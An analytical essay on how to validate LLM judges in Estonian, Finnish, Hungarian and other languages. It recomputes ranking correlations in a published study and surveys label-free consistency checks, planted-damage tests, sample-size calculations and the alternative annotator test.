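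The model order is stable across the three languages, but the scores vary. Mixtral's average grammar score is 1.63 in Estonian, 2.32 in Finnish and 3.97 in English. A developer who accepted any model scoring at least 2 would reject Mixtral in Estonian and accept it in Finnish. The scores alone can't show whether Mixtral's grammar is worse in Estonian or the judge is stricter in Estonian.

A stable ranking may still be wrong, so Chung and Freienthal go too far when they conclude that practitioners can use surface scores to compare languages "with confidence". For example, GPT-4.1-mini, which comes from the same company as the judge, ranks first for grammar and fluency in all three languages. If the judge gives higher scores to writing that resembles its own, it could do so in every language and τ would still be 1.

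### The coherence rankings

The coherence averages put the models in these orders:

- Estonian: GPT-4.1-mini, Claude, Llama 70B, Mixtral, Command-R, Llama 8B
- Finnish: Claude, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 70B, Mixtral, Command-R, Llama 8B
- Hungarian: GPT-4.1-mini and Claude tied, then Llama 70B, Mixtral, Llama 8B, Command-R

The Estonian and Finnish rankings differ only in the order of GPT-4.1-mini and Claude, so τ is (14 − 1) / 15 = 0.87. The Hungarian ranking has a tie at the top and reverses the last two models relative to the other two rankings. With the correction for ties, τ is (13 − 1) / √(15 × 14) = 0.83 for both comparisons with Hungarian.

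These values are far from the published ones, which also differ between the main text and the appendix.

| Language pair | τ in the main text | τ in the appendix | Inversions in the appendix | τ from the averages | Inversions from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian–Finnish | not given | −0.38 | 5 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Estonian–Hungarian | −0.06 | −0.14 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Finnish–Hungarian | −0.17 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.83 | 1 |

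The bar chart in the main text matches the appendix. The appendix describes the Finnish–Hungarian ranking as stable, but the main text uses that pair as an example of the breakdown.

The appendix figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Without ties, five inversions among 15 pairs give a τ of 0.33, and no inversions give 1.00. Many ties could produce the published combinations of τ and inversions, but the coherence averages contain only one tie across the three languages.

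Rounding can't account for the conflict. If more decimals broke the Hungarian tie, τ for the two Hungarian pairs would be 0.73 or 0.87.

Reordering closely matched models cannot make τ negative either, unless some of the weaker models also overtake the stronger ones. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude and Llama 70B are ahead of the other three models in every language, so nine of the 15 pairs are concordant. Even if the order within each group of three were completely reversed, τ would be (9 − 6) / 15 = 0.20.

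One model could occasionally overtake another in this way in a bootstrap draw, but not often enough. If sampling errors are roughly normal with the published standard deviations, τ should average about 0.8 over many draws for each pair of languages.

The English comparisons show a similar conflict, and only the Hungarian values are close. The τ calculated from the averages is 0.69 between English and Estonian (published as 0.06), 0.55 between English and Finnish (published as −0.33), and 0.50 between English and Hungarian (published as 0.56).

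Chung and Freienthal also used a permutation test to check whether there were more inversions than chance would produce. The test shuffles the language labels and counts how often the shuffled data have at least as many inversions as the real data. The p-value for Estonian–Hungarian coherence is 0.02 in the main text but 0.04 in the appendix table. In the same table, rankings that differ by a single inversion have p-values from 0.66 to 0.81. The coherence averages have one inversion per pair of languages, so they would probably not be close to significant.

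Even the published p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence. The study ran 30 such tests, one for each combination of five criteria and six pairs of languages, and reports no correction for multiple testing. If language made no difference, 30 tests at the 5% level would still produce one or two false positives on average.

The paper doesn't explain these conflicts. The correlations may come from a different set of scores than the published averages, or the calculation may have matched models incorrectly between languages. The averages could also be wrong, although the Estonian ones appear again in the prompt-language check, where a second scoring run ranked the models in the same order. Recalculating the averages and correlations from the individual scores would settle the question. The claim that coherence rankings collapsed depends on correlations that the published averages contradict.

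### Scores close to the maximum

The judge gave the three best models coherence averages between 2.89 and 2.99 out of 3, a clear ceiling effect. In Estonian, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 2.99 and Claude 2.98, so over 100 dialogues they lost about one point and two points, respectively. In Finnish, GPT-4.1-mini lost about three points and Claude about one. Because of these few points, the two models swapped places, the only change in order between the Estonian and Finnish rankings.

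The standard error shows how much a difference between two averages would typically vary if someone repeated the study with new dialogues. If the scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and there are n dialogues per model, then

standard error = √((s₁² + s₂²) / n).

For GPT-4.1-mini and Claude in Estonian, the standard error of the difference is √((0.09² + 0.13²) / 100) = 0.016, which is larger than the 0.01 gap between their scores. The judge's scores therefore give no good reason to rank either model first. Llama 70B's third place is more secure, because the model trails both by 0.05 to 0.10 in every language, or about two to three standard errors.

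Command-R and Llama 8B are also too close to separate in Finnish and Hungarian, where the gaps are 0.02 and 0.06 and the standard errors are about 0.07. But in Estonian, Command-R leads by 0.22, almost three standard errors. Llama 8B averages 2.34 there, compared with 2.62 in Finnish and 2.63 in Hungarian.

This is the clearest change in the coherence scores, and it may be due more to Llama 8B writing worse dialogues in Estonian than to how the judge scores Estonian. Llama 8B's messages were also more repetitive in Estonian than in the other two languages, as measured by self-BLEU.

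If the order within the two close pairs were random, τ between languages would vary from 0.73 to 1.00. The ceiling effect can therefore make the rankings less stable even when the judge hasn't failed, but it can't explain the negative values in the appendix.

The ceiling effect also makes the comparison with the surface criteria unfair. Estonian grammar averages range from 1.50 to 3.17 on a four-point scale, while coherence averages range from 2.34 to 2.99 on a three-point scale. A judge that scored both equally well would still produce a more stable ranking for grammar, because the averages are more spread out and small errors are less likely to change the order.

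Small changes in the judge's behaviour can also reorder models with close scores. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) changed the language of answers while trying to preserve their meaning, and 10–14% of the judge's verdicts flipped. According to the paper, that is enough to change the order of systems with similar scores.

A scale with more levels might separate the best models, but it can also make scores more sensitive to how the instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) paraphrased the instructions given to 25 judges and found that coherence scores were more sensitive to wording than scores for factuality, preference or relevance. Most of the difference came from the five-point scale used for coherence, since reducing the scores to "four or above" and "below four" removed 58.6% of it.

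Harder scenarios are probably a better solution, since they give strong models more chances to make mistakes. Another option for checking a judge against people is to choose outputs from the whole range of scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, did this because most of its scores were near the top. The average score from three judges correlated with the average from three humans at 0.80 for high-resource languages and 0.78 for low-resource ones.

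Such a sample contains enough poor outputs to test whether the judge recognises them. But a wider range of quality also tends to raise correlations, and the extra poor outputs mean the sample can't be used to calculate the models' normal averages.

### Recovering the settings

The rankings for setting recovery vary between languages. The published τ values are −0.15 for Estonian–Finnish, 0.10 for Estonian–Hungarian and 0.02 for Finnish–Hungarian. Calculating τ from the averages gives 0.14, 0.20 and 0.14, which are also low.

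One of those averages, the main table's recovery rate of 0.62 for GPT-4.1-mini in Estonian, looks wrong because the five rates in the paper's bar chart (0.04, 0.07, 0.48, 0.54 and 0.57) average 0.34. The other averages are consistent with the chart. Using 0.34 instead raises τ to 0.55 for Estonian–Finnish and 0.33 for Estonian–Hungarian.

These rates also may not measure the judge's understanding. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time for industry, 5% for the problem, and 50% for each of the other three settings, an average of 31%. Many of the models' averages are between 30% and 40%, so the judge did little better than guessing on their dialogues.

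The results for the customer's problem are especially strange:

| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29% | 13% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 84% | 74% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7% | 4% | 7% | 12% |

The judge identified the problem in 84% of Llama's Finnish dialogues, so it can evidently read Finnish, and trouble with the language is unlikely to explain why it identified the problem in only 13% of Claude's. Language is just as unlikely to explain GPT-4.1-mini's low rate in English. A problem such as cancelling an order should be easy to write about and recognise.

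Perhaps some models ignored the assigned problem. The study may also have compared some dialogues with the wrong records of their settings, which would push the rates towards chance however good the judge was. Chung and Freienthal describe the instability in this task as "task-dependent rather than language-dependent" and say that it limits the measure's use for diagnosing problems across languages.

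### Instructions in Estonian

English instructions might have impaired the judge's scoring of dialogues in other languages. To test this, a native speaker translated the instructions into Estonian, and the judge rescored the six models' Estonian dialogues.

Four averages in Chung and Freienthal's table changed by more than 0.05, although they report that every change was less than 0.05. Command-R's coherence fell from 2.56 to 2.45 and Llama 8B's from 2.34 to 2.24, while readability changed by 0.06 for both Llama 70B and Mixtral.

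The coherence ranking stayed the same, so the check supports the paper's conclusion for this judge and language. In the grammar ranking, only Mixtral and Llama 8B swapped places, a change as large as the one in the coherence ranking between Estonian and Finnish.

The check covered neither Finnish nor Hungarian, so it can't rule out a prompt effect in those languages. Mehrabi and colleagues found that the effect of translated instructions depends on the judge and the language. A single translation also shows little about how sensitive a judge is to wording within a language, which *JudgeSense* measured.

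### Six judges in Finnish

To test whether the instability was specific to gpt-5-mini, Chung and Freienthal compared it with five other judges: GPT-5.1 at two levels of reasoning effort, Qwen3-32B, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B. According to the appendix, the judges' average accuracy differed by less than 0.02 in each category. Chung and Freienthal take this as a sign that the instability is systematic and doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

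The comparison can't show this for coherence because it tested only setting recovery. It also used only Finnish dialogues, so it couldn't measure stability across languages on any criterion.

Even for setting recovery, the similar accuracies are weak evidence that the judges behave alike. The judges were right about 48–51% of the time on the agent's experience, 55–57% on the channel and 57% on the agent's type. Each of these settings has two options, so six judges guessing at random would also have averaged near 50%.

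Chung and Freienthal also calculated Spearman correlations between the judges' accuracies and found an average correlation of 0.66. Each judge has 30 accuracies, one for every combination of model and category. Two judges' accuracies will correlate partly because choosing between email and chat is easier than choosing among 49 industries. They could correlate even if the judges ranked the models differently within every category.

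Other research suggests the choice of judge can matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found substantial disagreement between judges in several languages, although each judge was reasonably consistent with itself. Agreement was higher and more stable for visible features, such as whether a response refused a request, than for cultural sensitivity. This makes the proposed divide between surface and pragmatic criteria plausible, but judging safety is a different task from scoring the coherence of support dialogues.

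### Making ranking stability a useful test

Measuring how stable a ranking is across languages requires no human labels, but a τ of 0.83 between two languages is hard to interpret without knowing how much the ranking changes when the language stays the same.

A team can check for a language effect by giving the judge two separate sets of Estonian dialogues from the same models and comparing the two rankings. If τ between them is also about 0.83, there is no sign of a language effect. If τ is 0.95 within Estonian but 0.40 between Estonian and Finnish, chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference. Repeating the comparison with several pairs of sets would show how much τ varies.

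Chung and Freienthal could have scored more dialogues, since they had about 1,670 per model in each language if they divided them evenly. Scoring 1,000 instead of 100 would cut the standard errors by a factor of about three. The standard error of the gap between GPT-4.1-mini and Claude in Estonian would fall from 0.016 to 0.005, so a true gap of 0.01 would be about two standard errors. More dialogues would reduce random variation but not any consistent bias in the judge.

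### The missing comparison with people

The paper states that the judge's evaluations "align imperfectly" with human judgements in Estonian, but it reports no correlation between the judge's and the annotators' rankings of the models. It also gives no item-level agreement and no human averages for individual models, so readers can't calculate the ranking agreement.

Only the overall fluency scores can be compared directly, because the annotators and the judge both used a 0–3 scale. The annotators' average is 2.11, while the mean of the judge's averages for the six models in Estonian is 1.64. The judge may be stricter, but the annotators' average could also be higher because more of the 100 dialogues they labelled came from the best models. The paper doesn't state how many came from each model. For coherence, the annotators answered yes or no and the judge used four levels, so their averages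 can't be compared.

Chung and Freienthal didn't calibrate the judge either, so steps three and four of their workflow are proposals they didn't carry out. Their study can't show how often a judge would pass step three or whether calibration would fix a judge that failed.

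## Checks of consistency that need no human labels

A developer can test a judge in a new language before hiring anyone to label outputs. The checks below control the texts as well as the prompts, while Chung and Freienthal's controlled generation controls only the prompts. The developer therefore knows how the verdicts should relate to each other, even without knowing which are right.

| Check | What the developer changes | What a reliable judge does |
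|---|---|---|
| Translation | The language of an item | Gives the same verdict |
| Language preference | The language of one of two equivalent answers | Declares a tie |
| Repetition | Nothing | Gives the same score again |
| Planted damage | The quality of one of two answers | Prefers the undamaged answer |

If a judge accepts an English answer but rejects a faithful Swahili translation of it, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If this happens with 14 of 100 answers, the judge has made at least 14 errors in 200 verdicts. The true number may be much higher, because the judge could have made the same mistake in both languages on any of the other 86 answers. Even a judge that is consistent on all 100 answers could be wrong about every one.

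### The same answers in 25 languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, a model trained for multilingual use. The judges evaluated answers to questions about a passage, solutions to maths problems, translations, summaries and dialogue replies. Together, the tasks covered 25 languages, but the dialogues covered only four. Each judge gave yes/no verdicts in one version of the test and grades from 1 to 5 in another.

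The paper reports an average Fleiss' κ of about 0.3, which looks too high because the values in its main table average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. On the passage questions, verdicts in Spanish and German agreed with those in English at κ = 0.30 to 0.61. On the maths problems, one judge's agreement between Telugu and English was 0.002.

Two of the results show how far κ can mislead when every answer is correct:

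| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | κ across languages | Matching verdicts between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, passage questions | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |

The last column comes from rearranging the formula for kappa to p = e + κ(1 − e). For GPT-3.5, chance agreement e is 0.977² + 0.023² = 0.954, so p = 0.954 + 0.14 × 0.046 = 0.96. GPT-4o has a much higher κ, yet it changed its verdict between languages more often and rejected a third of the correct summaries. This doesn't necessarily make GPT-3.5 the better judge, because the test includes only correct summaries and a judge that accepted everything would score 100%.

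Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Qwen2.5 showed no steady trend between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and on translations the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest. The largest Aya Expanse was more consistent than its smaller versions, but only slightly on translations.

Aya Expanse and Qwen2.5 72B both averaged 0.27 on yes/no verdicts, so multilingual training made no visible difference either. This is weak evidence about training because the models also differ in size and many other ways. A fairer test would compare one model before and after multilingual training.

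As a remedy, Fu and Liu propose a majority vote among Llama, Qwen and Aya Expanse. In their main table, the vote beat the least consistent of the three models in nine of ten settings, but beat the most consistent one in only two. The vote therefore protects a developer who hasn't compared the models from picking the least consistent one, but a developer who has measured all three would usually get more consistent judgments from the best one. Fu and Liu don't report whether the vote was more accurate.

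Asking the judge to explain its grades is an easier fix. When GPT-4o had to do this, κ rose from 0.25 to 0.32 on passage questions, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 on translations.

In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) gave the judge a right or a wrong answer with equal probability and reported accuracy alongside κ. Qwen2.5 7B was most consistent on exam questions, with a κ of 0.55, but only 56% of its verdicts on them were right, where guessing would get 50%. On story endings, its κ was 0.24 and its accuracy was 74%.

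These κ values need some caution because the same paper reports others that are impossible. GPT-4.1 reportedly had 94.6% accuracy on story endings and a κ of 0.29. With 5.4% errors per language, verdicts in two languages can differ on at most 10.8% of items. If half the answers being judged are right, κ must be at least about 0.78.

Voting across languages seems risky, judging by the paper's accuracy figures, which don't depend on κ. On questions about cause and effect, voting lowered Qwen's accuracy from 59% to 49%. Showing the judge its own verdicts and reasons from several languages, then asking it to reconsider, raised accuracy to 63%.

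### Errors that a translation check misses

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* used 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar, an English benchmark that labels which answer in each pair follows its instructions better. GPT-4.1 Mini translated the instructions and answers into Chinese, and four judges compared each pair in both languages. A developer could count the changed verdicts without labels, but LLMBar's labels also let us work out how many errors that count would miss.

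| Judge | Right in English | Right in Chinese | Right in only one language | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 14.1% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 14.1% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 10.9% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 10.6% | 7% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. Counting ties as wrong, GPT-4.1 Mini was wrong on 22.1% of comparisons in English and 28.3% in Chinese. The sum, 50.4%, counts comparisons it got wrong in both languages twice. Subtracting the 14.1% it got wrong in only one language and halving the result gives 18% wrong in both. For the two weaker judges, the translation check would miss more faulty comparisons than it finds.

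The check also needs a baseline, because swapping the order of the two English answers changed 9–15% of verdicts, about as many as translating them into Chinese did (11–14%). Many of these pairs are probably so hard for the judge that any small change can alter the verdict. But all four judges were also 3 to 6 points less accurate in Chinese, which is too consistent to be chance. Either they judge Chinese less well or the translations made the differences between answers less clear.

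The same study tested directly whether the judges prefer English by pairing the better English answer with its Chinese translation. The judges declared a tie 82–98% of the time, and when they chose a winner, they picked the Chinese version more often.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found the opposite with seven other judges. They paired a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse nearly always favoured the English answer, while M-Prometheus, a multilingual judge, nearly always favoured the one in the other language.

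The two results may differ because Zhou and colleagues' judges had to pick an answer. Allowing ties could hide a slight preference. Such a preference matters only if the judge compares answers in different languages, so a developer comparing six chatbots that all write Estonian can skip this check.

### Repeating the same judgement

The simplest check is to have the judge score the same answer several times. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small judges that can run on a local computer. Each judge scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

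| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from human scores | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama was more consistent when repeated, but its scores were further from the human scores. The gap between consistency and accuracy was widest in maths, where Llama's correlation with the human scores was only 0.03, compared with 0.59 for factual questions. Qwen's correlation was 0.51 in maths but 0.13 in reasoning.

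High repeatability may be weak evidence of these judges' quality. Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 0, even a bad judge will give nearly the same score every time. The answers also came from a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, so they hardly resemble the output of current chatbots. The annotators' scores correlated at 0.97 on average, which is unusually high for open-ended answers.

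Repeating a judgment can reveal a judge that is partly guessing, but not one with a stable bias. For the same reason, a majority vote over repeated runs may not help. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked language models to review code for computer chips. Three of the models reviewed each piece five times at a temperature of 0.7. They gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of items, and voting did not improve their accuracy.

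Results from Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) are a good argument for giving consistency more weight. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, they had 13 judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, showing every pair in both orders, and measured how often each judge's preference changed with the order. Across the judges, this rate correlated at 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar's hardest questions and at 0.89 with the error rate on another benchmark, RewardBench 2.

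Swapping the order is a harder test than repetition because the judge has to ignore an irrelevant change. The result supports using this check to drop the least stable candidate judges. But the judges ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which probably raised the correlations. A correlation across judges also doesn't show how often a particular judge is wrong in Estonian.

### Damaging a good answer on purpose

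The checks so far compare a judge's verdicts only with each other. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) makes a good answer worse and asks the judge to choose between the two versions, so the right verdict is known without human labels.

| Damage | What the judge should notice |
|---|---|
| Remove sentences from the end | Missing information |
| Reorder the sentences | Poor coherence |
| Change the numbers | Wrong facts |
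| Remove capitalised words and other likely names | Missing names |
| Repeat sentences at the end | Padding |

Padding is the only damage that makes the answer longer, so it tests whether the judge rewards length. KC applied each kind of damage at two strengths to ten answers per language, which gave 100 pairs, and showed the judge every pair in both orders. The only judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B.

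| Language | Verdicts for the good answer | Right in both orders | Changed with the order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63 | 37 | 0 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 59 | 36 | 5 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 40 | 52 | 8 |

The last three columns are numbers of pairs, calculated from the published accuracy and order consistency, assuming the judge never declared a tie. In English and Hindi, the judge was right every time its verdict stayed the same after the two answers were swapped. In Swahili, 8 of the 48 stable verdicts were wrong, so discarding the unstable ones would not have removed all the errors.

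KC combines the results into one reliability score:

score = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × order consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × position bias).

Position bias is how much more often the good answer wins in one position than in the other. The score also drops if the judge prefers padded answers more than half the time, which never happened. Swahili scores (0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.48) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.08) = 0.55, below KC's suggested minimum of 0.65, and Hindi scores 0.71.

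The gap in the combined score is 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score, not 23 points as KC describes it. KC also says that accuracy understates the gap, but the gap in accuracy is slightly larger, at 17.5 points. The combined score therefore adds little here, and its weights are a matter of choice.

Ten answers per language are too few for firm conclusions, as KC acknowledges. The damage may also leave some answers unchanged. The method for removing names may fail in Hindi and Arabic, which have no capital letters, and corrupting numbers has no effect on an answer without any. If the two versions are identical, a judge that picks the first one both times will look inconsistent even though there was no difference to detect. Someone who reads the language should check the damaged answers, which is much quicker than labelling outputs.

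### Planted damage and natural mistakes

A judge that misses crude damage is unlikely to notice subtler faults, but catching crude damage is weaker evidence that the judge is reliable, because natural mistakes can be harder to spot. Mahmud tested this on 42 chip designs, each with one bug that a language model had made while writing the code and another planted by changing a single operation. Twelve reviewing models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%), probably because a planted bug stands out, while a model's own bug is in code that otherwise looks right.

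The gap was wider in a study of database queries, *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026). Checks that relied on a judge held back 70–90% of answers with planted errors, but the full scoring system held back only 44% of the model's own wrong answers. It also held back over a third of the correct answers used as controls, so the figures for planted errors overstate how well the checks work.

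Judges also detect some kinds of damage better than others. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), they were good at spotting wrong doses and patient identifiers but much worse at spotting misreported clinical values. In nine of 40 cases where a judge wrongly passed a record as safe, the judge had nevertheless written in its explanation that the value contradicted the patient's file.

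*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) comes closest to testing whether deliberately damaged texts can replace human labels. The study used language models to damage texts to different degrees, then ranked automatic metrics by how well their scores tracked the damage. For question answering in Czech and Slovak, the correlation between this ranking and one based on human judgements was 0.77 to 0.96. For translation from English into Czech and Icelandic, it was only 0.27 to 0.51. The method's reliability therefore depended on the task, even within Czech. The study tested metrics such as BLEU, and LLM judges may behave differently.

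A developer can make the test more informative by planting faults that resemble natural ones. In Estonian support dialogues, for example, the developer could have the customer ask to return an item that hasn't arrived, or replace an idiomatic phrase with a literal translation from English. Either would be a better test than reordering sentences at random.

If the judge scores answers one at a time, the test also needs undamaged answers. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs in Mahmud's main test, but it rejected 59% of the correct code. It would have ranked among the best reviewers if the test had contained only damaged answers.

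## What a small expert sample can and cannot show

Repeated runs and planted faults can expose a bad judge, but only people who read the language can tell whether the judge's verdicts on ordinary outputs are right. In the second step of the workflow, experts therefore label about 100 outputs. Chung and Freienthal collected a sample of this size in Estonian.

### The Estonian labels

Three native speakers independently labelled the same 100 dialogues. For coherence, they judged whether the content made sense, yes or no. They answered "no" for illogical exchanges, problems that would never occur in any industry, and slips such as an email that opens by welcoming the customer to a chat. They rated fluency from 0 to 3, where 3 meant fluent speakers could have written the messages.

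The annotators found 84% of the dialogues coherent but many unnatural. They compared the writing to that of a "B2 level speaker", an upper-intermediate learner. In one dialogue, the agent opens with "Harald siin", a literal translation of "Harald here", where an Estonian would more likely say "Mina olen Harald" ("I am Harald").

Some of the labels reflect the prompts as much as the models. The annotators marked dialogues down for being too formal, even though the agents had been prompted to use a professional tone. The randomly combined scenarios may also have led to some of the "no" answers.

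Chance-corrected agreement between the annotators was κ = 0.385 for coherence and 0.321 for fluency. Chung and Freienthal call this "fair to moderate", but both values are only "fair" on the scale they use.

If each annotator called about 84% of the 100 dialogues coherent, a κ of 0.385 for coherence means that two annotators gave different labels about one time in six. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the annotators must have split on about 25 dialogues. That leaves only three or four dialogues that all three called incoherent. Another dozen had a two-to-one "incoherent" majority, which a single changed vote would have reversed.

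The judge scored coherence from 0 to 3, while the annotators answered yes or no, so comparing them on single dialogues requires a cutoff. Counting only a 3 as "yes" could give a very different result from counting both 2 and 3, and choosing the better-fitting cutoff afterwards would overstate the judge's agreement with the annotators. Asking the judge the same yes/no question removes the need for a cutoff.

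### What 100 labels can measure

For a share p measured on n outputs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). For 84 coherent dialogues out of 100, this is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 100) = 0.037. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true rate is probably between 77% and 91%, which is precise enough to establish that most of the dialogues make sense.

Ranking six models is much harder, because an even split gives each model only about 17 dialogues. The standard error of the difference between two models is √(2 × 0.84 × 0.16 / 17) = 0.13, so the margin is about ±0.25. If one model's true coherence rate is 90% and another's is 80%, the worse model comes out ahead in 14% of samples this size and ties in another 14%.

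These errors add up over a whole ranking. Suppose six models have true coherence rates of 70%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%. If experts label 17 dialogues per model, Kendall's τ between their ranking and the true order will average about 0.6. Even a judge that ordered the models perfectly would therefore average about 0.6 against the experts and would usually fail a test that allows only one rank inversion. With 100 labelled dialogues per model, the average rises to about 0.87.

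The small sample is a serious problem for the workflow's third step. If the judge correlates weakly with 100 expert labels, the cause may be the judge or the sample size, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

The usual formula for margins of error is also unreliable for small samples. If all 17 of a model's dialogues are coherent, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, has a lower limit of 17 / (17 + 1.96²) = 0.82. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 items and found that Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while the usual intervals did not.

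Only 16 of the dialogues are incoherent, so the sample is even smaller for checking whether the judge catches them. If the judge flagged 12 of the 16, the 95% Wilson interval for its true detection rate would run from 51% to 90%.

### How many labels a comparison needs

A team can calculate the required sample before paying anyone. Let δ be the smallest difference between two models that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) with a test at the 5% level, the number of outputs per model must be about

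n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) / δ².

For p = 0.84 and δ = 0.05, this gives 7.84 × 0.269 / 0.0025, or about 840.

| True difference between two models | Labelled outputs needed per model |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 840 |
| 10 points | 210 |
| 20 points | 53 |
| 35 points | 17 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends using such a formula in reverse, to decide whether an existing test set is worth running. Read this way, the last row means that 17 dialogues per model can reliably reveal only gaps of about 35 points or more.

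Giving both models the same prompts lowers the number. If a strange scenario makes both models write an incoherent dialogue, it lowers both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. Only prompts on which one model succeeds and the other fails help to separate them. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard choice for paired results, uses just those prompts. If d is the share of prompts on which the two models get different labels, then

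n = 7.84 × (d − δ²) / δ².

Suppose only model A succeeds on 7.5% of prompts and only model B on 2.5%. The models then differ on 10% of prompts and their scores differ by 5 percentage points, so the team needs 7.84 × (0.10 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 305 prompts. If the models differed on 20% of prompts with the same 5-point gap, the team would need about 620. Pairing therefore helps more when both models tend to fail on the same difficult prompts than when each fails at random.

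Even 305 prompts for six models require 1,830 labelled dialogues. Larger languages have this problem too. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) cites an earlier finding that detecting small differences between translation systems takes an infeasible budget. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that most comparisons in large sets of human preferences involve small margins and need far more judgements than people usually collect. An inconclusive result therefore often means the sample was too small, not that the models are equally good.

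Lee also shows that when all types of prompt are about equally informative, no way of dividing the judgements among them is much better than an even split. Curated prompts helped more, because they reduced the variance between prompts by a factor of 1.5. Large differences take less annotation to detect. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024) found that differences between summarisation systems emerged quickly on two collections of news articles.

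### Can the judge replace an annotator?

A sample too small to rank six models may still be large enough to show whether the judge labels individual outputs about as well as another annotator would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed a procedure for this, the alt-test, in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*.

1. Leave out one annotator, A.
2. For each output, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge and the share who agree with A. For graded scores, use the distance from their scores instead.
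3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as A, and how often A does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from A's result, because the judge is cheaper. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the judge's result is significantly higher than what remains.
5. Repeat for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and count the annotators the judge has beaten. It passes if it beats at least half.

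Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers, so a judge can "beat" an annotator even when it does slightly worse.

Take a hypothetical panel of three experts, A, B and C, who give yes/no labels to 100 dialogues. On any one dialogue, the judge matches more of B's and C's labels than A does only when B and C agree, A differs from them, and the judge gives their label. A matches more of their labels only when the judge differs from all three experts. If the judge differs from a unanimous panel on 15 dialogues, A is closer to B and C on those 15.

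| Expert left out | Judge closer | Expert closer | Judge's shortfall | p-value with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

When C is left out, the judge does at least as well as C on 85 dialogues, and C does at least as well as the judge on 90, so the shortfall is 0.05. The standard error is also 0.05, so the t-statistic is (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.05 = −3. The correction for three tests compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with limits of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The judge beats B and C but not A, so it passes with two out of three.

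With an allowance (ε) of 0.1, the same judge beats none of the experts. The result therefore depends on the allowance, so a team should set it before seeing the labels.

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and at least 30 outputs. In their experiments, 50 to 100 outputs were usually enough for a good judge to pass with an ε of 0.2, while an ε of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. They tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them.

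The Estonian sample meets these requirements, but a pass would mean little because most of the labels are "yes". A judge that called every dialogue coherent would contradict the whole panel on only three or four dialogues. It would also agree with the majority in about a dozen cases where only one annotator said "no". Its average shortfall would be about zero, so it would probably pass even with an ε of 0.1.

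Calderon and colleagues found the same problem with a set of news summaries. Experts had given 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and a small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores passed the test for that criterion. Across all four criteria, the correlation between its scores and the experts' was only 0.12.

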